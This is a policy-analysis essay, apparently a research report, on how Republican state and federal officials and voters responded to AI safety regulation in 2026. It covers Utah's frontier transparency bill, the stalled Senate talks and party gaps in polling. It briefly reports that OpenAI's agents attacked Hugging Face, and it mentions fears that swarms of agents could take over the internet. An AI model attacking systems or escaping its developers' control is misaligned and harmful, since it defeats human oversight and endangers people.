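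Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also spoke against preemption that November. The Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald includes her among the Republicans who feared that AI's rapid growth could undermine the party's populist appeal, a concern that goes a little beyond defending state authority. But her objection to preemption by itself could reflect support for either states' rights or AI regulation, so it is weaker evidence of support for regulation than DeSantis's two attempts to pass a chatbot bill.

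### Utah's frontier transparency bill

The clearest example of federal pressure on a Republican legislature is Utah's House Bill 286, which Republican Representative Doug Fiefia sponsored in January 2026. Unlike the laws that DeSantis and Cox signed, it dealt directly with catastrophic risk. The bill's text, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), defines such a risk using almost the same casualty and damage thresholds as the federal FRONTIER Act. The model must also contribute to the harm by helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

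Most of the FRONTIER Act's duties would have applied to companies with revenue of at least $500 million a year whose models met its computing threshold. These companies would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, they would have had to publish summaries of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators had taken part. They would have had to report a safety incident to a state office within 15 days, or to the police or another safety agency within 24 hours if it put lives in imminent danger. Companies with popular chatbots would also have needed a plan for protecting children. Fines could have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

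Utah's bill was stronger than Hawley's evaluation bill in one respect, because it covered the risks from models that a company uses only internally. Companies would have had to report on those risks every three months. They would also have had to report any loss of control that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and that might well have included the Hugging Face attack. But each company would have written its own safety plan and chosen its own danger thresholds, and Utah could not have stopped a release.

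A Utah House committee endorsed Fiefia's bill on January 27 by 8 votes to 0, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). White House officials then urged Fiefia in several conversations not to proceed. A source told Solender and Curi that the officials never offered specific changes that would make the bill acceptable.

On February 12 the White House sent the Utah Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The memo contains no legal argument and no threat of a lawsuit or a loss of federal money.

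The administration could have reasonably argued that if enough states adopted rules like those in Fiefia's bill, which resembled California's law on frontier AI, they would become a national standard before Congress had agreed to one. But because the bill was nearly a copy of California's law, it would have added relatively little work for companies that already had to follow that law. The bill even allowed Utah to set up alternative ways of complying if federal reporting rules turned out to be equivalent or stricter, which makes "unfixable" a strange description of it.

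Days after the memo, the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, which postpones a vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026). The bill went back to the Rules Committee on March 3 and died without a full House vote, according to the Better Utah Institute. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, which had supported the bill, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

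McKay had an interest in blaming the White House, and nobody knows how the Utah House would have voted. But her explanation is plausible. No one on the committee had voted against the bill, and the same legislature passed the deepfake law within weeks, so its members had no general objection to regulating AI. A bill on companion chatbots was also moving quickly while Fiefia's stalled, according to States Newsroom's *White House blocks Utah AI bill*. Fiefia's bill, which the White House had stopped, was the only one that imposed safety duties on frontier developers.

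Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that 50 Republican state lawmakers publicly protested this pressure in early March, writing to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials leaning on Utah and other states. They defended bills aimed at "mitigating risks at leading AI labs", a phrase much closer to catastrophic risk than the attorneys general's examples. One signer, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was rewriting his own bill to deny AI systems legal personhood. The signers are a small share of the several thousand Republicans in state legislatures, but they openly complained to a president of their own party. An opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), defended Fiefia's bill as measured because it created no new agency and left technical design to the companies.

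In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, and led by 69 percent to 31 in the partial count given by the Daily Herald's *Utah County primary*. He had campaigned against money from AI super PACs and technology oligarchs, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and he promised to continue his work on AI in the Senate. The result suggests that a Republican can oppose the White House on AI and survive a primary, but it doesn't prove that Republican voters wanted a frontier safety law. The state Senate's president lost on the same night, partly over a data center, and KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) describes a wider revolt against incumbents.

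### What Republican-led states have enacted

The measures that Republican-led states have passed or rejected follow a pattern.

| Subject | Laws in Republican-led states | Bills that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Florida: longer sentences for AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Texas: ban on using AI to make sexual content featuring children | Florida's AI Bill of Rights, passed twice by the Senate and blocked by the House |
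| Deepfakes | Utah: fake intimate images and provenance standards. Tennessee: imitations of singers' voices | |
| Data centers | Florida: electricity costs, water use and local control | |
| Government's own use of AI | Texas: ban on using AI to decide who gets welfare benefits | |
| Frontier safety | None | Utah's HB 286, which never got a vote of the full House |

Republican legislators readily punish people who misuse AI. Florida's law on abuse images, which DeSantis signed in March 2026, makes the crime a second-degree felony, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. They will also regulate data centers, which affect their constituents' electricity and water. Both of the failed bills would have put new duties on the companies that make the models. The White House had lobbied against them, and Republican legislative leaders stopped both without letting the full House vote. FSU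 College of Law's *After Session* (2026) calls Florida's approach "selective", which also describes Utah's.

These states are a useful test of the prediction because Republicans run their legislatures. In the US Senate, a handful of Republicans could defeat the moratorium by voting with a united Democratic Party. Fiefia's bill needed the cooperation of Republican leaders and didn't get it. That outcome is closer to what the forecasters expected than the attorneys general's letters would suggest. But the forecasters would have had trouble explaining why a Republican introduced the bill, or why Florida's Senate passed its chatbot bill almost unanimously.

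None of the enacted laws in the table does much about catastrophic risk. Florida's data center law could make computing power slightly more expensive there, but a company can build in another state. The drafters of the federal FRONTIER Act wanted to override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which Democrats govern.

Even in Utah, supporters did not rely on catastrophic risk to argue for the bill. In the floor debate, Fiefia told the story of a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He blamed the company for rushing its product out to beat a competitor and ignoring its own safety procedures. The same haste could lead a company to release a model that helps someone build a weapon, a danger his bill also covered, but he evidently thought his colleagues would care more about Adam.

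## Belief in the danger and support for a law: Republican officials in September 2026

Supporters of Utah's frontier safety bill had argued for it with the story of one teenager. In September 2026, members of Congress had to respond to warnings from people who build AI that it could kill everyone. Many forecasters had expected Republicans to both reject such warnings and oppose regulation, and Republicans' responses that month were the most direct test of that prediction.

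### The warnings and Trump's reply

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

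Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He pointed to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, thought the risks were overblown.

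Trump first responded in Ireland on September 13, when he acknowledged a need for some rules but gave no specifics, and attributed the warnings to unidentified "negative forces" (PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). The next day he posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one.

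Trump likened the warnings about AI to the Russia investigation and to his two impeachments, and he suggested that the people calling for guardrails had also warned about climate change. This was a very clear elite cue, because a Republican voter who knew nothing about AI could tell from these comparisons which side to take.

The posts contain two arguments that don't fit together well. One is that the danger is invented. The other is that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that Trump had used it to stop Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. If the danger were invented, a strong president would have little to guard against. The second argument is more useful to Republicans who oppose new laws, because they can accept it and still believe AI is dangerous.

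### What Republican lawmakers told reporters

By September 18, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) quotes MS NOW as calling this "an unusually broad break with Trump". Most of the lawmakers acknowledged that Trump's position should not be the party's, but they had trouble agreeing on what the party's position should be.

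Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said "It's not a hoax" and advised anyone telling the president otherwise to look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Tillis was also the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, so belief in the danger had not made him a supporter of those laws. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana described "the Terminator risk" that AI systems might become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us". Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he didn't see the concerns as a hoax, and Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers shouldn't be "cavalier" about them.

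These statements vary in strength. Kennedy was talking about irreversible loss of control, which is a catastrophic risk. A lawmaker who only declines to be cavalier might have hacking or job losses in mind. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", but that is a judgment about voters, and someone who privately agreed with the president could make it.

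House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by narrowing what he had said. According to Johnson, the president meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years" and was calling the opposite prediction a hoax. Johnson also pointed out that the election was 49 days away and suggested that the media were exaggerating a catastrophe, as they had before. His reading is hard to reconcile with Trump's post, which dismissed "all other things bad" along with the end of humanity. Johnson rarely contradicts Trump, but here he chose to defend a weaker claim than the one Trump had made.

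MS NOW interviewed a dozen or so of the about 270 Republicans in Congress, around 5 percent, and they were not a random sample. Reporters choose whom to stop in a corridor, and a split in the president's party makes a better story than agreement. Tillis was retiring and had little to fear from Trump. The bias could also run the other way, because some Republicans who thought the danger was real must have preferred not to contradict a president who had just called it a hoax.

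Five days later, another set of interviews, Raw Story's *I'm not buying it* (2026), gave nearly the opposite impression. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said he had heard "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning they wanted the government to protect their profits from competitors. Senator Rick Scott of Florida recalled that when he was governor, businesses that asked for regulation wanted to keep out competition. He added that people with families shouldn't be building something that would kill them. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later.

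All three senators were questioning the companies' motives, which is reasonable but doesn't settle whether the danger exists. Their explanation also fits some of the people giving the warnings less well than others. Coxon, for example, lost money by speaking out. Trump had argued that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Cruz thought it would secure their dominance. They can't both be right about the same rules, though both could be wrong. Budd opposed slowing down because China wouldn't, but he wanted the companies to focus their engineering on safety, so he evidently thought AI posed some danger.

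### From belief to a vote

A Republican who tells a reporter that AI is dangerous has taken the first of four steps. The others are wanting government to act on the danger, backing a particular bill, and voting for that bill even though the president opposes it. Each step is harder than the one before, so fewer Republicans are on record as having taken it.

| Step | Republicans who had publicly taken it by the end of September 2026 |
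|---|---|
| Saying the danger is real | Tillis, Kennedy, Norman, Van Drew, Thune, Rogers |
| Wanting government to act | Thune, Rogers, Hawley, Langworthy, Luna |
| Backing a particular bill on frontier AI | Thune, Cruz, Hawley, Obernolte, Moran |
| Voting for it against the president | Nobody, because no such bill reached the floor |

The officials named here are examples rather than a full count. The most important is John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader. Asked on September 14 whether AI threatened humanity's existence, he said that there were "potential consequential risks" and that guardrails on frontier models made sense to him, although he wanted a "light touch" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). Nine days later he went further, saying "I do think that the threats are real" (Kight (2026), in *Thune believes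 Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). He also complained of "fear mongering", so he was not endorsing Coxon's forecast.

Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, asked for more than Thune did. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that he said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development" until government could catch up. This was a notable departure for a Trump ally. Rogers was also running in a swing state, had no vote in Congress, and could adopt the position without saying which bill would put it into effect.

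Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted Congress to hold a special session on AI. Representative Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating it. Tillis wanted the industry to first start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself, and then Congress "could codify some of" the results, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

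Among the Republicans sponsoring bills, Josh Hawley was pressing for a vote on his testing program. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas had a bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. Moran, whose tone was very different from Rogers's, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for deliberate and prudent policymaking, though his bill would create a power over AI companies that no federal official now has.

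Cruz's case shows that officials don't always accept the warnings about AI before they work on a law. In September he dismissed much of the alarm as self-interested while negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks involving biological and nuclear threats. He may find a terrorist with a pathogen more believable than a machine that escapes control. A forecaster who considered only whether Republicans believed the "doomers" would not have expected Cruz to help write safety legislation.

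Johnson's position is less clear. Over a few days he said that everyone felt "a sense of urgency to create guardrails", that Congress "may need to do something", and that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". He told NBC he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution". He preferred to start with a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies.

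His argument that the companies could slow down by themselves came from David Sacks, who said that if Anthropic and OpenAI really think AI is moving too fast, they can stop without forcing their competitors to do the same. This is a fair test of how much the companies are willing to lose, but it has an obvious gap as policy, because a company that slows down alone leaves the most advanced AI to whichever rivals are least worried.

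The fourth row of the table is empty mainly because of the House schedule, and courage has little to do with it. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and Johnson used them for a bill meant to keep data centers from raising other customers' electricity costs. A group of House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*), but he let members go home. The electricity bill passed, but members didn't have to defy Trump to vote for it, because his White House also wanted to show voters that data centers wouldn't raise their electricity costs.

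### The Thune–Klobuchar bill and the FRONTIER Act

The proposal with the most powerful Republican backing was a bill Thune was writing with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Cruz, whose Commerce Committee would handle it. It built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. The three senators had not published a new text by the end of September, so descriptions of it depend on them and their aides, whose accounts differed.

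According to Stan (2026), relaying Reuters reporting in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

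Thune described the bill in milder terms. He said it would make companies responsible for reducing the risks of frontier models, reporting serious ones and planning how to deal with them. Companies could choose whether to have their models tested before release.

If the final bill combined voluntary tests with a power to block models, that power would depend on the tests, because officials can't block a dangerous model they know nothing about. A company with a worrying model would have good reason to decline the test. The duty to report risks would help, provided the company looked for them and reported them honestly.

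The FRONTIER Act, the House bill led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies on outside checks that companies can't refuse.

| | Thune–Klobuchar draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty on developers | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks, report serious risks | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk |
| Outside checks | Testing before release, voluntary in Thune's account | Independent audit every year |
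| Power to stop a model | Yes in Reuters' account, extent undecided | Commerce secretary could suspend it, at first for 45 days |
| State laws | Would override them | Would override those on developers' catastrophic-risk duties |
| Stage at the end of September | No published text | Referred to House committees |

Obernolte did not press for a quick vote on his own bill. He told Axios he wasn't sure that keeping the House in session for more of September would be "the catalyst for that". At a Washington event that also featured Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, Trahan said the bill should "just be the start". She wanted the Commerce Department to supervise AI safety publicly, instead of leaving it to the national security agencies. Some safety advocates and Democrats disliked the bill because it would override state laws.

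### Why the Senate talks stalled

The Senate negotiators seemed close to a deal on September 10, when Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce a bill the following week. By the next morning, however, Gold (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had made her concerns public in that dispute. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the election was "essentially shut".

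Thune identified two sticking points. Democrats wanted to require testing before release, and Cantwell wanted the Commerce Department to have authority to write AI rules, which Thune feared would give the executive branch too much power. Cantwell was not part of the negotiations, but Thune said Klobuchar was trying to win her support. Cantwell also opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

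The talks therefore failed over how strong a law should be, with the Democrats holding out. A forecaster who expected Republicans to unite against regulation would not have predicted this. But Thune's version, with voluntary testing and no state laws, might have amounted to the light federal standard that opponents of regulation already wanted. The power to block a release would have made it stronger than that, but negotiators had not settled the scope of that power when the talks stopped.

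Thune could not promise that Trump would sign his bill. He had spoken with the president privately and thought Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails. He thought Trump was reacting to the "paranoia and noise" and preferred that companies secure their own systems. Thune had an interest in telling other Republicans this, because they would be more willing to back the bill if they didn't expect a veto, but Trump's public statements gave them little reason to believe him.

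Other Republican leaders were in no hurry. John Barrasso of Wyoming, Thune's deputy, saw no solution ready for a vote, and several senators said that colleagues had not discussed AI regulation in depth at the party's policy lunch on September 15. Cruz had canceled one committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on children's safety. On September 29, he and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the earliest chance for a committee vote would be the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

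### A mostly Democratic alarm

Axios, which covered these weeks closely, reported less of a Republican revolt than MS NOW did. Kight and colleagues described the panic in Congress as "mostly on the Democratic side". Solender found that dozens of members, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Boudreaux (2026), in *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*, named Hawley and Representative Chip Roy of Texas as two of the few Republicans who were cautious about AI, and judged that most of the others worried more about overregulation. Republicans on the House Science Committee publicly echoed Trump and promoted their investigation into whether foreign interests were behind opposition to data centers.

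These reports conflict less than they appear to. MS NOW asked Republicans whether the president was right, and a fair number said no. Axios was mostly reporting on members who had demanded action unprompted. A lawmaker can believe that AI is dangerous and still do nothing about it for months. The two parties seem to have differed more in how urgently they wanted to act than in whether they thought AI was dangerous.

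Democratic leaders also gave their party a much clearer cue. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, called on Congress to act "immediately" and wanted to slow AI development. Barack Obama was privately urging Democrats to make AI a top priority. Any party gap that opened among politicians that month came at least as much from Democrats moving toward regulation as from Republicans moving away from it.

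But Democrats disagreed about what to do. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted to ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators, while others wanted a committee to study the subject. One senior House Democrat took a view close to Rick Scott's, saying of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and thought extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of the people who made them.

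### After the midterms

Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October, lawmakers in both parties and the White House saw AI executives as a political liability and were losing patience with them. That could lead Republicans toward regulation or give them another reason to ignore the executives' warnings.

Republicans then lost both chambers. In late November, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reported that leading Democrats were demanding new restrictions after Axios described safety alarms inside the frontier companies. Neither the Thune–Klobuchar bill nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by early December.

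In January Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda and Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee. If Cantwell is still the committee's senior Democrat, she will be in line to lead it, and she can then write compulsory testing into a bill instead of asking Thune for it. In the House, Lieu has proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, but in September Jeffries had not decided whether to create one.

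Democrats will still need some Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take 67. Thune, Cruz and Hawley all backed federal action on frontier AI in September, but a Democratic bill would be harder for Republicans to support than the one Thune was drafting. Thune had rejected mandatory testing and Commerce Department rulemaking, the two things Democrats most wanted to add.

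## Concern and party difference among Republican voters

Most Republican voters want the government to regulate AI more than it does. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 61 percent of Republicans favored more regulation, along with 74 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of independents. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but pollsters of other leanings have also found that most Republicans support some kind of regulation.

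A Republican senator could take the 61 percent support as a sign that voting for an AI law would not anger most of the party's voters. The forecast about voters, however, concerned the party gap, which is the Democratic share minus the Republican share, here 74 minus 61, or 13 points. Support and the gap can grow together, so most Republicans can be worried about AI while the parties sort on it. For example, support for more regulation among all adults rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, and it could have risen in both parties but more among Democrats.

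### Pew's repeated questions

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives the results by party, counting independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

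| More concerned than excited | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | mid-40s | about −15 |
| Summer 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |

The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate from Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), which puts that year's gap at about 15 points. Pew also began the 2021 question by explaining what AI programs do, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others.

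Between 2021 and 2023, worry rose by about 15 points among Democrats and nearly as much among Republicans, so the gap between the parties barely changed. Most of the increase followed the release of ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the share of all adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent the next summer.

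Over the following two years, the figure for all adults barely changed, from 52 to 50 percent, but the party gap shifted by 14 points. Worry fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats.

A swing of 14 points is almost certainly too large to be sampling error. In a typical Pew survey, the margin of error is about 3 points for each party, so it is about 4 points for the gap between them. The 1-point gap of June 2025 is therefore a statistical tie.

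Republicans had moved in the direction the forecasters expected. But the forecasters had predicted that Republicans would end up less worried than Democrats, and in June 2025 the two parties were equally worried. The gap might have been closing for good, or Democrats might have been on their way to becoming more worried than Republicans.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited when Pew asked the question again in June 2026, but it breaks the answers down by age instead of party. The party gap could have changed even though the total held steady. The two parties are of similar size, so if concern had risen by five points among Democrats since 2025 and fallen by five among Republicans, the total would have stayed about the same and the gap would have reached 11 points.

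### Trust in the government and in the companies

Pew reports 2026 figures by party for two more of its repeated questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults with one from 2024.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
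| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

The answers about government changed more, but they are weaker evidence of people's views on AI. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, so many people were probably judging the president. A Democrat who has no confidence in Trump's officials to regulate AI may still want strict rules. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while 36 percent trusted the United States to do so.

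The question about companies is the best evidence that voters are sorting by party. Companies are not elected, so the answers should depend less on which party holds office. Pew asked the same question both times, and a 12-point gap between the parties opened where there had been none. Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions by almost equal amounts. Still, 53 percent of Republicans lacked confidence in the companies.

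Republicans' views of AI may since have stopped improving. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans were still the most trusting political group, but the share expressing trust had fallen from 41 to 35 percent in a year, the largest drop of any group. Nearly eight in ten American adults told Gallup they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade.

### How much of the change is about the president

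Voters tend to worry less about the country's problems when their own party holds the White House. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ evaluations of the economy remain negative* (2026) shows that in September 2024, under Biden, 85 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods, a gap of −21 points (Democrats minus Republicans). By April 2025, three months into Trump's term, the figures were 57 and 78 percent, a gap of +21. Republicans and Democrats faced the same prices, so most of that 42-point swing must have come from their feelings about who was in charge.

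The much smaller 14-point swing on AI between 2023 and 2025 also spans a change of president. Some Republicans may have stopped worrying about AI because they felt better about who was running the country. If so, they could start worrying again under a Democratic president, and the change would be less lasting than the forecasters had in mind. Pew also asked its question in August 2024, so a party breakdown from that survey would help show whether Republican worry fell before or after Trump's election.

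In July 2026 figures on the same page, 53 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. That 8-point gap was one of the smallest on Pew's list of economic worries.

| Very concerned about, July 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unable to find jobs | 57% | 29% | +28 |
| The cost of housing | 73% | 52% | +21 |
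| The cost of healthcare | 78% | 58% | +20 |
| The price of electricity | 57% | 48% | +9 |
| The role of AI in the economy | 53% | 45% | +8 |
| How the stock market is doing | 17% | 18% | −1 |

Democrats were more worried than Republicans about nearly everything that summer. If general unhappiness with Trump added some points to the gap on each issue, little of the small 8-point gap on AI may have been about AI itself.

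Almost half of Republicans were very concerned about electricity prices, slightly more than were very concerned about AI in the economy. This gives a Republican legislator who wants AI built quickly a good reason to make data centers pay for their own power. But Pew asked about electricity prices in general, and many people blame high bills on something other than data centers.

### A large gap and almost none in the same poll

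The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States. A majority of Republicans held this view, but their share was 22 points lower than that of Democrats.

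The same people barely differed by party when AP-NORC asked what the government's priorities should be. About eight in ten adults, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. The parties also agreed on protecting workers and promoting innovation.

People can easily agree on aims like these because endorsing them doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. David Sacks, who thinks most safety rules are a mistake, could call human control very important without changing his position on any bill. But calling the pace too fast means criticizing what the companies are doing now and, by implication, the president who encourages them. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax ten days before the poll began, while leading Democrats were calling for a slowdown. So the parties' voters seem to want many of the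 same things from AI policy but to disagree about whether the country is on course to get them.

They also differed over two of the possible priorities, minimizing environmental harm and competing with other countries. Given the disagreement about the environment, a campaign about data centers will probably win more Republican support by objecting to their effect on electricity bills than by objecting to their effect on the climate.

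### Why the polls don't form one trend

Pew found a party gap of +1 in June 2025 and +8 in July 2026, and AP-NORC found +22 that September. These figures don't establish that the parties sorted rapidly and almost smoothly, because the three questions were about different things and the gap depends heavily on the question. AP-NORC found both a large gap and a negligible one in the same sample.

The answer options also affect the results. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 38 percent chose that answer in June 2025. Some of them would surely say AI is moving too fast if asked. A party whose members choose the middle answer more often will look less concerned on Pew's question than on one without a middle answer.

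In the most closely comparable poll, from May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought the pace of AI was too fast, a gap of 9 points. The Democratic figure is almost identical to the one in AP-NORC's poll four months later, but the Republican figure is 14 points higher than in AP-NORC's poll. One explanation is that many Republicans changed their minds over the summer or after Trump's remarks in September.

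The two pollsters' methods could also explain some of the difference. YouGov interviews people who sign up for its panel, while NORC recruits a random sample. In February 2026, when Pew asked about the pace of AI and let people say they weren't sure, 63 percent of adults called it too fast. AP-NORC's total in September was nearly the same, at 64 percent, so opinion among the public as a whole may not have changed. Still, a difference in method would more likely have lowered the figures for both parties, and the Democratic figure didn't change. A real drop among Republicans is therefore fairly likely, though far from certain.

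For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. They found that 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society, and they called it "a relatively nonpartisan issue". Their summary suggests that Republicans were 10 points more likely to see at least some benefit, but their table gives about 76 percent for both parties. Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to support industry funding for AI research, which doesn't fit the idea that Republicans had become the party more enthusiastic about AI.

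Eleven months later, the gap between the parties was much wider. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from September 18 to 21, just after Trump's remarks, in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". These figures leave out people who thought the risks only somewhat serious, so 29 percent is not the share of Republicans who were worried. But Eom and colleagues had also counted only the stronger answers, and they found hardly any gap.

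| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI very or extremely risky for society | October 2025 | 49% | 47% | +2 |
| AI moving too fast (YouGov) | May 2026 | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| AI's risks very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AI developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| More regulation of AI | October 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
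| More anxious than hopeful about AI | October 2026 | 46% | 34% | +12 |

No pair of rows measures a change exactly, but together with Pew's question about companies, the rows make it probable that a real party gap opened during 2026, with Democrats more worried than Republicans. The size of the gap is much less certain. It was large when pollsters asked how serious the danger was or whether to worry about the pace, and smaller when they asked about regulation.

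### Whether Trump's remarks moved Republican voters

The September polls seem to fit Matthew Levendusky's work on elite cues. Trump gave Republicans a clear signal, and within two weeks pollsters found wide gaps between the parties. The timing can't show that he caused them, because an Anthropic researcher's warning, an essay by the company's chief executive and urgent demands from Democratic leaders all came in the same month. Democrats may have reacted to those while Republicans' views stayed the same.

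A survey experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would tell a random half of their respondents that Trump opposes new guardrails, tell the other half nothing, and then ask everyone the same question about AI. Any difference between Republicans in the two halves would be the effect of hearing Trump's position. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a statement from Josh Hawley or Steve Bannon to test whether a dissenting Republican can offset Trump's influence.

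The Institute for Family Studies came close to this in its May 2026 poll. Trump voters favored safety testing more than Harris voters did when the question mentioned the White House, but not when it didn't. This suggests that a cue from Trump can raise Republican support for regulation as well as lower it. But the poll was not an experiment, because everyone saw both questions and the questions differed in other ways.

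Trump's dismissal may have persuaded some Republicans, but many remained concerned. More than half of Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, and in October a majority told Navigator they wanted more regulation.

### China and the cost of slowing down

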